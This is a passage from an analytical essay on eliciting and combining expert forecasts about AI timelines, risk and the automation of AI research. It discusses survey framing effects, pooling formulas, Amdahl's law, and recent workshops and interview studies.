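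Respondents may also have read "occupation" as including physical work, or as requiring employers to replace people. Sarma and colleagues made the second mistake in their review of AI forecasting, where they write that the full-automation estimate requires economic deployment, although the question explicitly excluded it. If professional reviewers misread the question this way, many respondents probably did too.

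Another part of the survey gives some support to the earlier date. Respondents estimated how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered since they entered it. Extrapolating at a constant pace gives a median of 19 years, which is much closer to the 24 years for every task than to the 93 years for every occupation. But this extrapolation concerns one research area at a time, and the slowest area could delay the others, so it doesn't justify quoting either date without the other.

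### Two ways to ask for a date

The survey used two formats to ask when something would happen. In the fixed-years version, respondents gave the probability that the event would have happened by each of several dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead. In the fixed-probabilities version, they gave the number of years until the probability of the event reached 10, 50 and 90 percent. Someone who believes there is an even chance within 20 years should answer "50 percent" when asked about 20 years in the first version, and "20 years" when asked about 50 percent in the second.

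Respondents gave later dates for high-level machine intelligence when asked how likely it was by given years (fixed years) than when asked when it would reach given probabilities (fixed probabilities). The 50 percent point was 34 years away in the fixed-years group and 17 years away in the fixed-probabilities group. The 2016 and 2022 editions had also produced later dates with fixed years. Nobody knows which format is more accurate, so the organizers give them equal weight, which results in the published date of 2047. The fixed-years format alone would have given about 2057, and the fixed-probabilities format alone about 2040.

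The change between editions is easier to trust than the dates because each edition used both formats. Even the group with the longer estimate in 2023 gave 34 years, which was shorter than the combined estimate of 37 years in 2022. The organizers added four publication venues for the 2023 edition, but respondents from the original two held very similar opinions to the full sample.

Wording matters even more for small probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute asked college graduates about the risk of human extinction from AI. Some answered with a percentage, while others gave odds of "1 in X" after seeing examples of the odds of rare events. Grace and colleagues report that the two sets of answers differed by a factor of almost a million.

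Respondents to the Expert Survey on Progress in AI gave their answers as percentages, so the 5 percent median may partly reflect the format. Many people who consider an event very unlikely may write a small whole number such as 5 without meaning 1 in 20. Grace and colleagues reply that AI researchers have quantitative training and may be less easily swayed by the format. They add that respondents who had thought more about AI risk gave higher probabilities of extremely bad outcomes. The first point is plausible but untested here. The second is weak, because people have more reason to think about a danger if they already believe it is likely.

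The survey's own versions of the extinction question differed much less. The median answer was 5 percent when the question asked whether AI advances would cause human extinction or similar disempowerment, and 10 percent when it covered only cases in which humans fail to control AI. A narrower event can't be more probable than the broader one that includes it, but the two sets of answers were similar. The share of respondents who gave at least 10 percent was 47 percent for the broad version and 51 percent for the narrow one. Since people tend to choose round numbers, this small difference is enough to move the median from 5 to 10.

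### Forecasts compared with events

Forecasts for some of the survey's 39 tasks can already be compared with later evidence. In 2023, respondents gave AI a 50 percent chance of being able to replicate a high-quality machine-learning paper within 12 years, and to research and write one within 19 years, by about 2042. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which reports that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research. That would require much more than writing one good paper. This is only a belief, but the people who hold it work with the systems every day, and the date they have in mind is many years before 2042.

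Another task was finding and patching a security flaw, and the pooled forecast was at least a 50% chance that AI could do this by 2033. The computer scientist Dawn Song, commenting on the same statement, wrote that AI agents can now discover and exploit vulnerabilities in real-world software. AI can therefore already do the first half of the task, well before that date. The forecasts for mathematics were less accurate, since respondents expected AI to take 27 years to solve long-standing unsolved problems and it solved several in 2026.

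Taken together, the tasks that AI achieved early suggest that the 2023 respondents underestimated the pace of progress. A single early arrival doesn't refute a forecast, because a 50 percent chance by 2042 allows for some chance by 2026. The early arrivals also aren't independent evidence, since all these tasks benefited from the same burst of progress. Respondents in 2016 may have overestimated the pace, as 15 of the 18 tasks that AI Impacts also asked about that year had later dates in the newer surveys.

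The test is also lopsided, because the survey called a task feasible if one of the best-resourced labs could do it within a year, whether or not it chose to. A success shows that the task is feasible, but a task may remain undone because no lab has tried it.

Outside research and software, the evidence fits a steadier advance. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) collected more than 60,000 evaluations by experienced workers of AI performance on over 6,000 text-based job tasks. On tasks that take a person about an hour and a half, models succeeded roughly 60 percent of the time in the second quarter of 2024 and more than 70 percent by the third quarter of 2025. If the trend continues, success rates on most text-based tasks will reach 88 to 97 percent by 2030. Even that would be far from doing every task better than people, because the study counted minimally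 sufficient work as a success and left out physical work. But improvement across so many kinds of work at once makes it harder to believe that occupations will become automatable seventy years later than tasks.

### Asking for reasons

A probability alone doesn't show whether the person who gave it has weighed the arguments about AI risk or never heard them. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts about their familiarity with ideas from AI safety research, their objections to the field and their reactions to its arguments.

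The experts fell into two broad camps, those who saw AI as a tool that people can control and those who saw it as an agent that may escape control. Although 78 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, only 21 percent had heard of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to pursue the same intermediate goals, such as avoiding being switched off. The least concerned experts were also the least familiar with such ideas.

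The unconcerned might worry more if they knew the arguments, but worried people also have more reason to read about AI safety, and a single questionnaire can't distinguish between the two explanations. With 111 respondents, the percentages are also rough. Field's result still helps in interpreting the larger survey, because it suggests that some low estimates come from people who considered the arguments and rejected them, and others from people who have never encountered them.

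University College London researchers asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about what worried them most about AI. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation says its survey suggests they are not. AI Impacts points out that only 4 percent of the people invited to that survey responded. Even with a perfect sample, the results needn't conflict with those of the 2023 survey, because a researcher can put the chance of extinction at 5 percent and still worry most about something already happening. In the 2023 survey, 86 percent of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, more than for any other scenario on the list.

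### What a survey can do that a small panel can't

A panel of a dozen specialists couldn't have discovered most of these problems. AI Impacts needed hundreds of people in each group to find the gap between answers to fixed-year and fixed-probability questions. A panel that uses only one of these formats may have the same bias without anyone noticing. A large survey can also compare parts of the field. For example, respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the others.

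Contacting every author at a set of venues also reduces the effect of the organizers' own preferences on who is asked. The Harvard audience shows how much a self-selected group can differ from the profession, and a panel of people known for their views on AI risk could differ just as much. Researchers can use a survey to check how unusual a panel is.

A larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of what the respondents think. The 2023 curve has a narrower margin of error than the 2022 curve because more people answered, not because they agreed more. The dates that individual respondents gave were still scattered across the century.

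Repeating the same questions shows when opinion changes. The date by which researchers gave AI a 50 percent chance of being able to do every task shifted by one year between 2016 and 2022, and then by thirteen years in the fourteen months that included the release of ChatGPT. Such comparisons are unreliable when the wording changes. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of AI researchers favored slowing or stopping frontier development. In the 2023 survey, 35 percent said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic about humanity's future. Opinion may well have hardened, but the questions are too different to say by how much.

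Each edition also draws a new sample, so a shift can reflect new people entering the field as well as established researchers changing their minds. A 2019 survey addressed this by recontacting some of the 2016 respondents and also surveying a new sample. According to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), it was the first to do this for forecasts of AI progress. The newly contacted researchers gave a 50 percent chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2060, which was not significantly different from the 2016 result.

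## Why averages mislead when experts reason from different models

Averaging forecasts works well when experts agree about how something works and differ only over the details. Two engineers who use the same formula for the load on a bridge may disagree about the weight of the traffic, and the average of their figures is a sensible estimate. Experts on AI often forecast from different models of what causes what, and two such experts may both consider the average of their forecasts nearly impossible.

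Some disagreement about AI comes from differing definitions, but Sarma and colleagues find that much of it remains when definitions are held constant. They write that people with similar training who work in the same organizations and look at the same data often reach very different conclusions about timelines and risk. This would be explained if they reason from different models, although differences in temperament or incentives could also contribute.

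### An invented panel on research speed-up

Suppose organizers ask six experts how much faster AI research would go if AI systems did their share of the work 100 times as fast as people. Three of the experts apply Amdahl's law, which the computer architect Gene Amdahl proposed in the 1960s to show the limits of speeding up only part of a job:

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Here f is the share of the work that gets faster, and s is how many times faster it gets. If a project takes people 100 days and AI can do 80 percent of it 100 times faster, then f = 0.8 and s = 100. The 80 days shrink to 0.8, but the other 20 remain, so the project takes 20.8 days and the speed-up is about 4.8. Even infinitely fast AI would leave those 20 days, so the speed-up cannot exceed 5.

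The other three experts accept this arithmetic but expect f to rise above 0.8 as AI takes over more of the work that people still do. Once f reaches 0.99, the formula gives a speed-up of about 50, and more if f keeps rising. The panel is invented, but people who study the automation of AI research do disagree about such bottlenecks.

The two groups disagree about more than the value of f. Experts who share a model can disagree about an input, but they agree on how changing it would change the answer. One test is to ask both groups what would happen if AI became ten times faster again. The fixed-share group would raise its answer from 4.8 to just under 5. The rising-share group would raise its answer much more, because it thinks the advances that make AI faster also let it do more of the work.

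The law of total variance splits the spread of the answers into a part that arises within the groups and a part that arises between them:

Var(X) = E[Var(X | M)] + Var(E[X | M])

X is an expert's answer and M is the model behind it. The first term is the average variance among experts who share a model, and the second is the variance of the group means. Suppose members of the fixed-share group put f at about 0.75, 0.80 and 0.85, and the others also differ somewhat among themselves.

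| Group | Answers | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 0.7 |
| Rising share | 40, 50, 60 | 50 | 66.7 |

The average variance within the groups is about 34. Each group's mean is 22.5 away from the overall mean of 27.5, so the variance between the groups is about 506. The total is about 540, and 94 percent of it comes from the difference between the models. Better measurements that settled every disagreement within each group would remove only the other 6 percent. Recruiting more experts of both kinds would make the overall mean more stable but would not bring the groups closer together.

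This calculation requires knowing which model each expert uses, and most surveys don't ask. Analysts can't infer the models by splitting the experts into those with high answers and those with low ones, because that split will produce a large difference between the groups for any set of answers. They need separate evidence about the models, such as written reasons or answers to questions like the one about faster AI.

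### What happens to a plan built on the mean

The mean of 27.5 describes neither group's expectations. Suppose a regulator wants to inspect AI companies each time they make a year's worth of progress at today's pace. It should inspect about every ten weeks if the speed-up is 5, and every week if it is 50. A regulator that plans for 27.5 will inspect every 13 days, which is more than five times as often as it needs to if the speed-up is 5. If the speed-up is 50, the companies will make almost two years' worth of progress between inspections. The regulator would probably do better to start with inspections every ten weeks and prepare to switch to weekly ones if AI begins taking over the remaining work.

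For some decisions, the mean is the right number. An investor who considers the two models equally likely, and whose profit is proportional to the speed-up, needs only the mean to calculate the expected profit. But if the regulator bases an inspection schedule on the mean, the schedule will be wrong whichever model is correct.

Reporting a full probability distribution can help, depending on how the analysts combine the experts' answers. If they average the probabilities that experts give to each possible speed-up, the result has one peak near 5 and another near 50, so a reader can see the disagreement. If they average the experts' quantiles instead, the result hides the disagreement. Suppose one expert's 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles are 4, 5 and 6, and another's are 40, 50 and 60. The averaged quantiles are 22, 27.5 and 33, which looks like a fairly confident forecast but excludes every value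 that either expert considered likely.

### The choice of pooling formula

The same problem arises with the probability of a single event. In the adversarial collaboration on AI risk, the two sides gave median probabilities of 20 percent and 0.12 percent that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The simplest way to pool these is the arithmetic mean, which adds the probabilities and divides by their number:

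p = (p₁ + p₂) / 2

This gives about 10 percent. A common alternative is the geometric mean of the odds. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 20 percent corresponds to odds of 0.25. With two forecasts, the analyst multiplies the odds, takes the square root, and converts the result back into a probability:

o = √(o₁ × o₂), and p = o / (1 + o)

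This gives about 1.7 percent. The two formulas use the same forecasts, but one result is about six times the other. The formulas also respond to different changes in the forecasts.

| Forecasts | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| 20% and 0.12% | 10.1% | 1.7% |
| 20% and 0.012% | 10.0% | 0.5% |
| 40% and 0.12% | 20.1% | 2.8% |

If the skeptics cut their forecast to a tenth, the arithmetic mean would hardly move, while the geometric mean would fall by about two-thirds. If the worried group doubled its forecast, the arithmetic mean would double and the geometric mean would rise by about 60 percent. The analyst's choice of formula therefore determines whose changes of mind matter most.

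The blog post *Average probabilities, not log odds* defends the arithmetic mean when one of several models is roughly right and nobody knows which. The probability of an event is then the average of the models' probabilities, each weighted by the chance that its model is correct. If the chances are equal, this is the arithmetic mean. The post also shows that the geometric mean of the odds can give inconsistent answers. Suppose exactly one of three events must happen, and each of three experts gives 50 percent to a different event and 25 percent to each of the others. The geometric mean of the odds gives each event about 32.5 percent, for a total of about 97 percent. Analysts can rescale the results to add up to 100 percent, but then the probability of one event depends on whether they also asked about the others.

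Several readers disagreed. One gave the example of ten people estimating the chance of winning a lottery. Nine say 1 in 100 million and the tenth says 1 in 10. The arithmetic mean is about 1 in 100, which would make the ticket seem well worth buying. Others said that on yes-or-no questions on the forecasting site Metaculus, the geometric mean of the odds and the median had both been more accurate than the arithmetic mean.

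A simulation that one reader ran helps explain when the geometric mean does better. The simulated forecasters all watched the same stream of information but stopped at different times. Those who watched longest tended to give the most extreme probabilities, so it made sense to give extreme answers more influence. Many ordinary forecasting questions may be like this. But when forecasters use rival models of AI, a forecast of 0.12 percent may be extreme because of the forecaster's assumptions, so it doesn't show that the forecaster knows more. The Metaculus results are evidence for the geometric mean, but they come from resolved questions, and catastrophe forecasts for 2100 can't be tested that way.

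No formula that uses only the forecasts can be right in every case. The same post gives an example in which two experts start at 50 percent on a claim, find independent evidence against it, and each end at 25 percent. Someone who combined their evidence would end at 10 percent. If both experts had instead started at 10 percent and risen to 25 percent, the combined evidence would justify 50 percent. In both cases the analyst sees two forecasts of 25 percent, so both formulas return 25 percent.

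When forecasts rest on rival models, the arithmetic mean is easier to justify, but only if the weights are defensible. Weighting the models equally assumes that they are equally likely to be right. Anyone who reports 10 percent for the catastrophe question is making that assumption, whether or not they have thought about it.

### Evidence that both models predict

In principle, events should eventually show which model is better. Bayes' rule says how far an observation should shift a person's belief from one model to the other:

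new odds = old odds × P(observation | model A) / P(observation | model B)

Suppose AI systems score much higher on coding tests next year. The rising-share model gives this a probability of 0.8 and the fixed-share model gives it 0.7, because under both models, AI gets better at its part of the work. The higher scores would therefore multiply the odds in favor of the rising-share model by 0.8/0.7, or about 1.14, moving someone who started at 50 percent to 53 percent. Both groups could correctly say that events went as they expected.

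Suppose AI takes over most of the research tasks that people still do. If this has a probability of 0.8 under one model and 0.2 under the other, observing it changes the odds by a factor of 4, and the same person moves from 50 to 80 percent confidence in the first model. A larger effect would require eleven independent observations of the weaker kind, which would be hard to collect because several test results from the same year are unlikely to be independent.

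Good questions are therefore those to which the models assign very different probabilities. Such a question may be a crux, meaning its answer would bring two disagreeing people's beliefs closer together. A question can be important, precise and easy to check without being a crux. For example, Sarma and colleagues suggest that planners should reconsider the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI substantially automates more than 50 percent of AI research. That would seriously surprise people who expected little automation, but it wouldn't help to choose between the two groups on the invented panel, because both already expect AI to do at least three-quarters of the work. A measured speed-up of 10 would be much more useful, since even the member of the fixed-share group who puts f at 0.85 believes the speed-up can't reach 7.

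Organizers should ask for these probabilities before the event, because afterward people can easily persuade themselves that their model had predicted it. Asking beforehand can also reveal that two experts who thought they disagreed expect the same things for the next several years. They may still disagree about 2100, but they can't use near-term results to settle who is right.

### When to keep the experts apart

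Keith (1996), in *When is it appropriate to combine expert judgments?*, warned against treating the share of experts who hold a view as the probability that the view is correct. He was writing about climate change, where analysts were beginning to merge scientists' judgments into single estimates. The number of experts who hold a view depends on factors like funding, fashion and who trained whom. In an elicitation, it also depends on whom the organizers invited.

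The catastrophe forecasts show how much the makeup of a panel can matter. With equal numbers on each side, the arithmetic mean is 10 percent. With three worried experts for every skeptic, it would be 15 percent, and with the proportions reversed it would be 5 percent, though nothing about AI would be different. A large random sample would solve part of this problem, because the proportions would reflect the field instead of who was invited. It wouldn't answer Keith's objection, since a majority of a field can be wrong about a question that nobody has been able to test.

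Morgan, who had worked with Keith on elicitations of climate scientists, preferred to keep experts' answers separate for a related reason. He wrote in 2014 that if the experts' models are very different, the combined distribution may not represent anyone's view. *Use (and abuse) of expert elicitation in support of decision making*, the source of this advice, treats uncertainty about the form of the model and when to combine judgments as separate issues.

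Morgan's firmest rule is never to feed a combined distribution into a non-linear model, one in which equal changes to an input don't always produce equal changes in the output. Amdahl's law is non-linear. Averaging an f of 0.8 and an f of 0.99 gives 0.895, which produces a speed-up of 8.8. Calculating the speed-up for each f first gives an average speed-up of 27.5. Analysts can avoid this error by keeping both values of f, with a probability for each.

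Misleading averages are harder to avoid when a model has several inputs. Suppose a disaster requires two steps. One expert gives the first step a probability of 0.9 and the second, if the first happens, 0.1. Another expert gives 0.1 and 0.9. Both believe the chance of disaster is 9 percent. But an analyst who averages their answers to each step gets 0.5 and 0.5, which implies a 25 percent chance. Averaging each step separately ignores which answers came from the same expert, and here it produces a forecast that both experts would reject.

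Reporting experts separately also lets analysts check whether the disagreement affects the decision. *Four Common Simplifications of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis do not hold*, a study of river rehabilitation, found that experts sometimes differed considerably in how they valued the same objectives. It argues that such differences can be useful because they may reveal different schools of thought, and suggests working out how each set of judgments affects the assessment. If every set favors the same policy, the decision maker can adopt it without settling the dispute. The study also notes that some experts may just be consistently optimistic or pessimistic, so a wide spread alone doesn't prove that their models differ.

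### The case for combining anyway

A decision maker may not be able to use twelve separate answers. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, point out that the next stage of an analysis often requires a single distribution. If the analyst doesn't supply one, somebody else may combine the answers informally, perhaps by trusting the expert they find most impressive. A published formula at least lets others see how the analyst combined the answers. In Cooke's classical model, analysts can also score the combined forecast on test questions, as they would score an expert.

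Averages also have a good record, as Cooke's studies showed, and part of the reason is mathematical. For any set of numerical answers:

(average − truth)² = average of (answer − truth)² − variance of the answers

Since a variance can't be negative, the squared error of the average is never larger than the experts' average squared error. Even for the invented panel, if the real speed-up is 5, the average answer of 27.5 has a squared error of about 506, while the experts' average squared error is about 1,046. By this measure, using the average is better than picking an expert at random.

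But the guarantee is weak. In the same case, all three members of the fixed-share group are within 1 of the truth, while the average is off by 22.5. The average compares well with a randomly chosen expert only because half of the experts are badly wrong. Averaging limits the error from choosing the wrong group but doesn't ensure a good estimate.

Averaging is most accurate when the experts' errors are fairly independent and fall on both sides of the truth, so that they cancel. This is plausible when experts share a model and estimate its inputs separately, but much less so when one group is right and everyone in the other is wrong in the same direction. Defenders of averaging can fairly point out that both models may be wrong. If f rises but then stalls at around 0.97, the speed-up will be about 25, and the average will be closer to the truth than any of the six experts' estimates. An analyst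 who reports only the two groups' views could miss this possibility.

A reasonable compromise is to average within each group, report the groups separately, and give a single overall figure only when a decision requires one. The analyst should then state the weight given to each model and show how the figure changes with different weights. The test questions in Cooke's method could help set those weights, but only if the models disagree on some of them. If both models predict the test answers equally well, a good score is little help in deciding which to trust on the main question.

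### Asking for the model before the numbers

All of this depends on knowing the experts' models. Morgan describes one approach, which is to build the rival models into the questions. For a study of cancer risk from low doses of formaldehyde, John Evans and colleagues drew probability trees, diagrams that branch wherever more than one answer is possible. The branches represented alternative accounts of the biological processes, and the experts judged how likely each account was to be correct.

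With a tree for the research example, experts would first estimate how likely f is to level off or keep rising, and then estimate the speed-up in each case. An expert might give 70 percent to leveling off, with a speed-up of 5, and 30 percent to a continued rise, with a speed-up of 50. The expert's mean is then 18.5, but the tree also records the estimates behind it. It may show that two experts with very different means agree on the speed-up in each branch and differ only on how likely each branch is. The main drawback is that experts can judge only the models on the tree, so the organizers must already know what the serious alternatives are.

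Morgan's card-sorting tasks help to find out. Before the interview, he and his colleagues work with the experts to write cards that each name a factor affecting the quantity of interest, and they include blank cards for any missing factors. In the interview, the expert sorts the cards by how strongly each factor influences the quantity, then by how much it contributes to the uncertainty. The two orders can differ. On the invented panel, everyone might agree that AI's speed strongly influences research, while only the rising-share group would say that much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing which tasks AI can learn.

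The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, or MTAIR, has applied a similar idea to arguments about AI catastrophe. Its researchers are building a software model that calculates the likelihood of various kinds of failure. Nodes in the model stand for disputed hypotheses, and links show how the hypotheses affect one another. If experts agreed on this structure, the team could ask them for a probability at each node, perhaps average the answers, and run simulations. But experts disagree about the structure too. Some think that AI systems will have acceptable goals by default, while others think that hardly any possible systems would, which is a different kind of disagreement from one over whether a certain kind of AI will arrive by 2030 or after 2050.

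The team therefore starts with a pile sort, a technique from anthropology and sociology. Participants receive cards with terms related to AI safety and group them however makes sense to them. They can add missing terms or put copies of a card in several piles. As they work, the interviewer asks what the terms mean, why certain cards belong together, and whether other people would agree. The team wants to find out whether experts understand the questions in the same way before asking for any numbers. A forecast date for "high-level machine intelligence" is of little use if respondents mean different things by the term, or if some of them reject the concept.

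The project also plans to include doubts about the model itself, such as whether its structure is right and whether anyone can forecast so far ahead. This is more honest than reporting a precise result from a structure that many experts reject. But someone still has to decide how much weight to give those doubts, and experts may disagree about that too.

The team had tried the pile sort only on its own members when it described the method, and it hadn't found a clear way to summarize the results except in long written discussions. The interviews also take up the time of leading researchers, who have little to spare. The pile sort is a sensible way to find out what people disagree about, but there is no evidence yet that it leads to more accurate forecasts.

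## A workshop, interviews and conditional forecasts on automating AI research

Real experts also disagree about how much AI could speed up AI research, as the invented panel did. In 2025 three groups of researchers asked experts about automating AI R&D. One held a workshop, one conducted interviews, and one asked for probabilities given hypothetical conditions. Each group chose its own participants, so the method can't explain every difference in the results. But the studies are easier to compare than most because they covered nearly the same subject at nearly the same time.

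Automating AI research attracts attention because it could create a feedback loop. AI systems would help build better AI systems, which would be more useful for building the next ones, and progress could accelerate until years of advances take months. People usually call this an "intelligence explosion", a phrase that the early computer scientist I. J. Good used in the 1960s. Whether the loop would speed up or die out depends on how AI research works inside a few companies, where outsiders can see little of it.

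### Why people at the workshop talked past each other

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University, held a closed-door workshop for a day and a half in July 2025. Participants included AI researchers, policy experts and forecasters, and came from government, academia, civil society and frontier AI companies (those that build the most advanced models). The workshop report, *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026), describes views and arguments but gives no vote counts or probabilities, so readers can't tell how many people held each view.

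Participants with strong opinions mostly expected either rapid progress toward highly automated research and very advanced AI, or slower progress that levels off much earlier. The organizers repeatedly found that people talked past each other because they had different models of how automation proceeds. Toner and colleagues describe four of these models.

In the first model, growth compounds. AI initially does a small share of the research and raises productivity by perhaps 20 percent. As it learns to handle longer and more complex tasks, the gain grows to 10 times, then 100, then 1,000. Some tasks are hard to automate at first, but faster research soon solves this, leaving people with almost nothing to do. In the second model, AI also takes over more and more of the work, but growth fades because each round of research yields too little improvement to drive the next.

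The third, the bottleneck model, applies Amdahl's law. AI automates certain activities, such as writing code and running experiments, but can't devise whole research programs or operate data centers, so those tasks limit the overall pace. In the fourth, the set of human tasks keeps expanding because, whenever AI takes over some of the work, researchers discover that further progress requires a new kind of contribution that AI can't yet make. Progress may be very rapid, but people remain central to it.

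Sorting experts into optimists and skeptics would hide these differences. Full automation of AI research would refute the bottleneck model, for example, but someone who expects a fizzle could accept full automation and still predict a plateau. Someone who believes human tasks will expand could accept very fast progress and still reject the claim that people will drop out of the process.

The organizers concluded that evidence might not settle the argument in advance, because each side can explain away results that seem to favor the other. At the time of the workshop, AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected slow progress could call this a sign of limited general intelligence, while people who expected fast progress could answer that the models only lacked good software tools and would catch up once somebody built them. If AI takes over more research tasks,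 those who expect fast progress can argue that this will speed up the automation of the rest. Those who expect slow progress can reply that the automated tasks were unusually easy to specify and check, so rapid progress on them only means that AI will reach the next obstacle sooner.

Both replies are plausible, but neither commits the person giving it to a prediction that can be checked. Organizers could ask for predictions with deadlines. Someone who blames poor tools could say by what date better ones should have fixed the problem, and someone who expects progress to stall could say which task will still need a person in two years. Toner and colleagues report no predictions of this kind.

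Participants also disagreed about how automated AI research would affect the rest of the world. Some thought it obvious that AI capable of such research would succeed at many other things. Others thought it would need expensive new data for each field. The answer depends partly on how much data a system needs to learn an unfamiliar task, and partly on how much other sciences rely on slow trial and error. If both are serious obstacles, governments would have some time to respond after the companies' research is automated and before the effects are felt elsewhere.

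### The indicators and the policy options

Participants still thought better data would be worth having. They proposed and ranked many indicators. The published selection marks those that seem especially easy to collect now and those that would be especially valuable.

| Kind of indicator | Easy and valuable | Valuable | Easy | Neither mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad AI capabilities | Completing tasks that take people a long time | Handling "messy" tasks; learning new facts and skills on the fly | | |
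| Benchmarks for AI research | | | Engineering; conducting experiments | Ideation; strategy and leadership |
| Signs inside companies | Pace of AI R&D progress; researchers' impressions | Size and sophistication of tasks delegated to AI | Gap between internal and public models | R&D spending; employment; changes in the tasks that research involves |

Benchmarks can give early warning because AI must be able to do a task before companies can rely on it, but test conditions differ from real work. Information from inside companies reflects real use, but it comes later and is often secret. The benchmarks are ranked by type of work, from engineering at the lowest level to strategy at the highest, but Toner and colleagues knew of none for the top two levels. Evidence about the hardest work might therefore appear only shortly before full automation. As a partial substitute, they suggest measuring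 how quickly AI moves from one level to the next.

A weakness of the markings is that changes in the tasks that research involves received neither mark, although this indicator bears most directly on the choice between the first and fourth models. The set of human tasks is expanding if researchers keep taking on new kinds of work that AI can't do, but not if their list of tasks only gets shorter. Several of the favored indicators mainly show that AI is improving, which both camps already expect.

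The group didn't settle on strong policy recommendations. Participants were most interested in transparency. Companies could disclose key indicators, voluntarily or by law, and share sensitive details only with the government. New protections could cover employees who report dangerous but legal activities. Some people with government experience warned that a legal duty to disclose could backfire, since companies that now share information informally might let their lawyers decide what to release. Other options included safety rules for models that companies use only internally, emergency plans for a sudden jump in capabilities, controls on computing hardware, and intelligence gathering on foreign developers.

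Participants broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and justifies preparing now. This is less agreement than it seems, because someone who puts the chance at 2 percent and someone who puts it at 60 percent can both accept that claim.

### A search for near-term disagreement that failed

*AI 2027*, which Thomas Larsen co-wrote, describes a scenario in which AI automates AI research and progress then accelerates dramatically. *AI as Normal Technology*, by Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, argues that AI's effects will be gradual, like those of electricity or the internet. At the workshop, Larsen, Kapoor and the researcher Nicholas Carlini spent two days looking for strongly held disagreements about the next few years and were surprised to find none.

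Carlini then brought in other authors from both sides and drafted *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Asterisk published in November 2025. It lists eleven points of agreement. All the authors thought AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028. None would be very surprised if, at the end of 2029, it still couldn't reliably book a flight on an ordinary website. They thought "strong AGI", meaning AI that can do virtually everything as well as the best people, would probably not arrive before 2029. The three *AI 2027* authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Both sides also favored more transparency, independent audits and technical expertise in government, and agreed that rapid AI progress in secret would be dangerous.

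This was more demanding than a survey because the authors rewrote the text several times, until each accepted it as a statement of their own views. Kapoor and Narayanan had argued in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that people committed to one worldview find it hard to understand another. Repeated joint drafting is a sensible way to address that difficulty.

The result suggests that events before 2029 may not show which side is right. The forecasts the two sides share could also be wrong. Both expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently. Within about a year of the article, AI had solved several long-standing problems in mathematics, which is hard to reconcile with that expectation. Comparing the two sides' forecasts couldn't have revealed this error, because both sides made it.

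The article contains something close to a crux. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that their view will have failed if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the decade. They had also written that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, the feedback loop in which AI builds better AI. But these events would come near the end of the process, when there might be little time left to prepare. The two sides also disagree about the earlier evidence. *AI 2027* treats scores on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take a person about a day, as an important sign of how close automation is, but Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that such scores show much about real jobs.

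### Twenty-five interviews

Interviews allow follow-up questions, as workshops do, but participants answer without colleagues listening. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with 25 researchers, out of 182 invited, in August and September 2025. The interviewers found seven participants through a search of published papers, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. To widen the range of views, they asked early participants to suggest people who might disagree with them. Seven participants worked at frontier companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

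Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reasons were that it would amplify the other risks, which came up in 18 interviews, and that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, which came up in 17. Six participants worried that whoever automated AI research first would gain too much power.

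Field and colleagues looked for people who had worked on self-improving AI or thought about it, so the result doesn't show that 80 percent of AI researchers share the concern. In 16 interviews, participants expressed technical doubts about explosive growth. Since 20 of the 25 participants named the risk, at least 11 must have both named it and expressed such doubts. A survey that asked only for a probability would probably have recorded some of them as unconcerned.

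Company researchers mostly saw a clear path to automation through steady improvements. Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles. All the researchers at frontier companies said that their colleagues regularly discussed the feedback loop, and one said that company leaders encouraged this. Another participant said that people who raised the subject in universities risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

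The gap has at least three possible explanations. Company researchers have used the newest systems and watched earlier objections fail, so they may know more. People who believe in rapid progress may also be more likely to join a company. Companies also have a financial reason to exaggerate, since they need investors. Participants suggested all three, but the interviews can't show how much each contributes, and a comparison of seven company researchers with nine academics is only suggestive.

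Fifteen participants, including people on both sides, distinguished having research ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder for AI. Two added that AI can already produce plenty of ideas and that the hard part is telling good ones from bad. Yet participants most often mentioned coding ability when Field and colleagues asked them what milestones to watch or what would change their minds. Coding ability may be easier to observe, but 17 of them already expected AI to master coding on its way to research, so they would learn little from further progress there.

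The counts drawn from the interviews are approximate because of how the researchers classified the answers. Field alone developed the categories, and for the charts the researchers had Claude, Anthropic's AI model, classify each transcript. They didn't measure how closely two human readers would have agreed. The abstract and the body of the paper give different figures, for example. The abstract says that 17 of the 25 interviewees expected companies or governments to increasingly keep advanced research systems for internal use. In the body, only 10 of the 20 people with a clear answer expected companies to keep such models internal, while 6 had mixed views and 4 expected public release. The two counts may answer slightly different questions.

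Almost all participants favored transparency, but they were split on "red lines", fixed limits that would trigger a strong response from companies or governments. One forecaster said that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger it is meant to catch.

### Conditional forecasts from eighteen people

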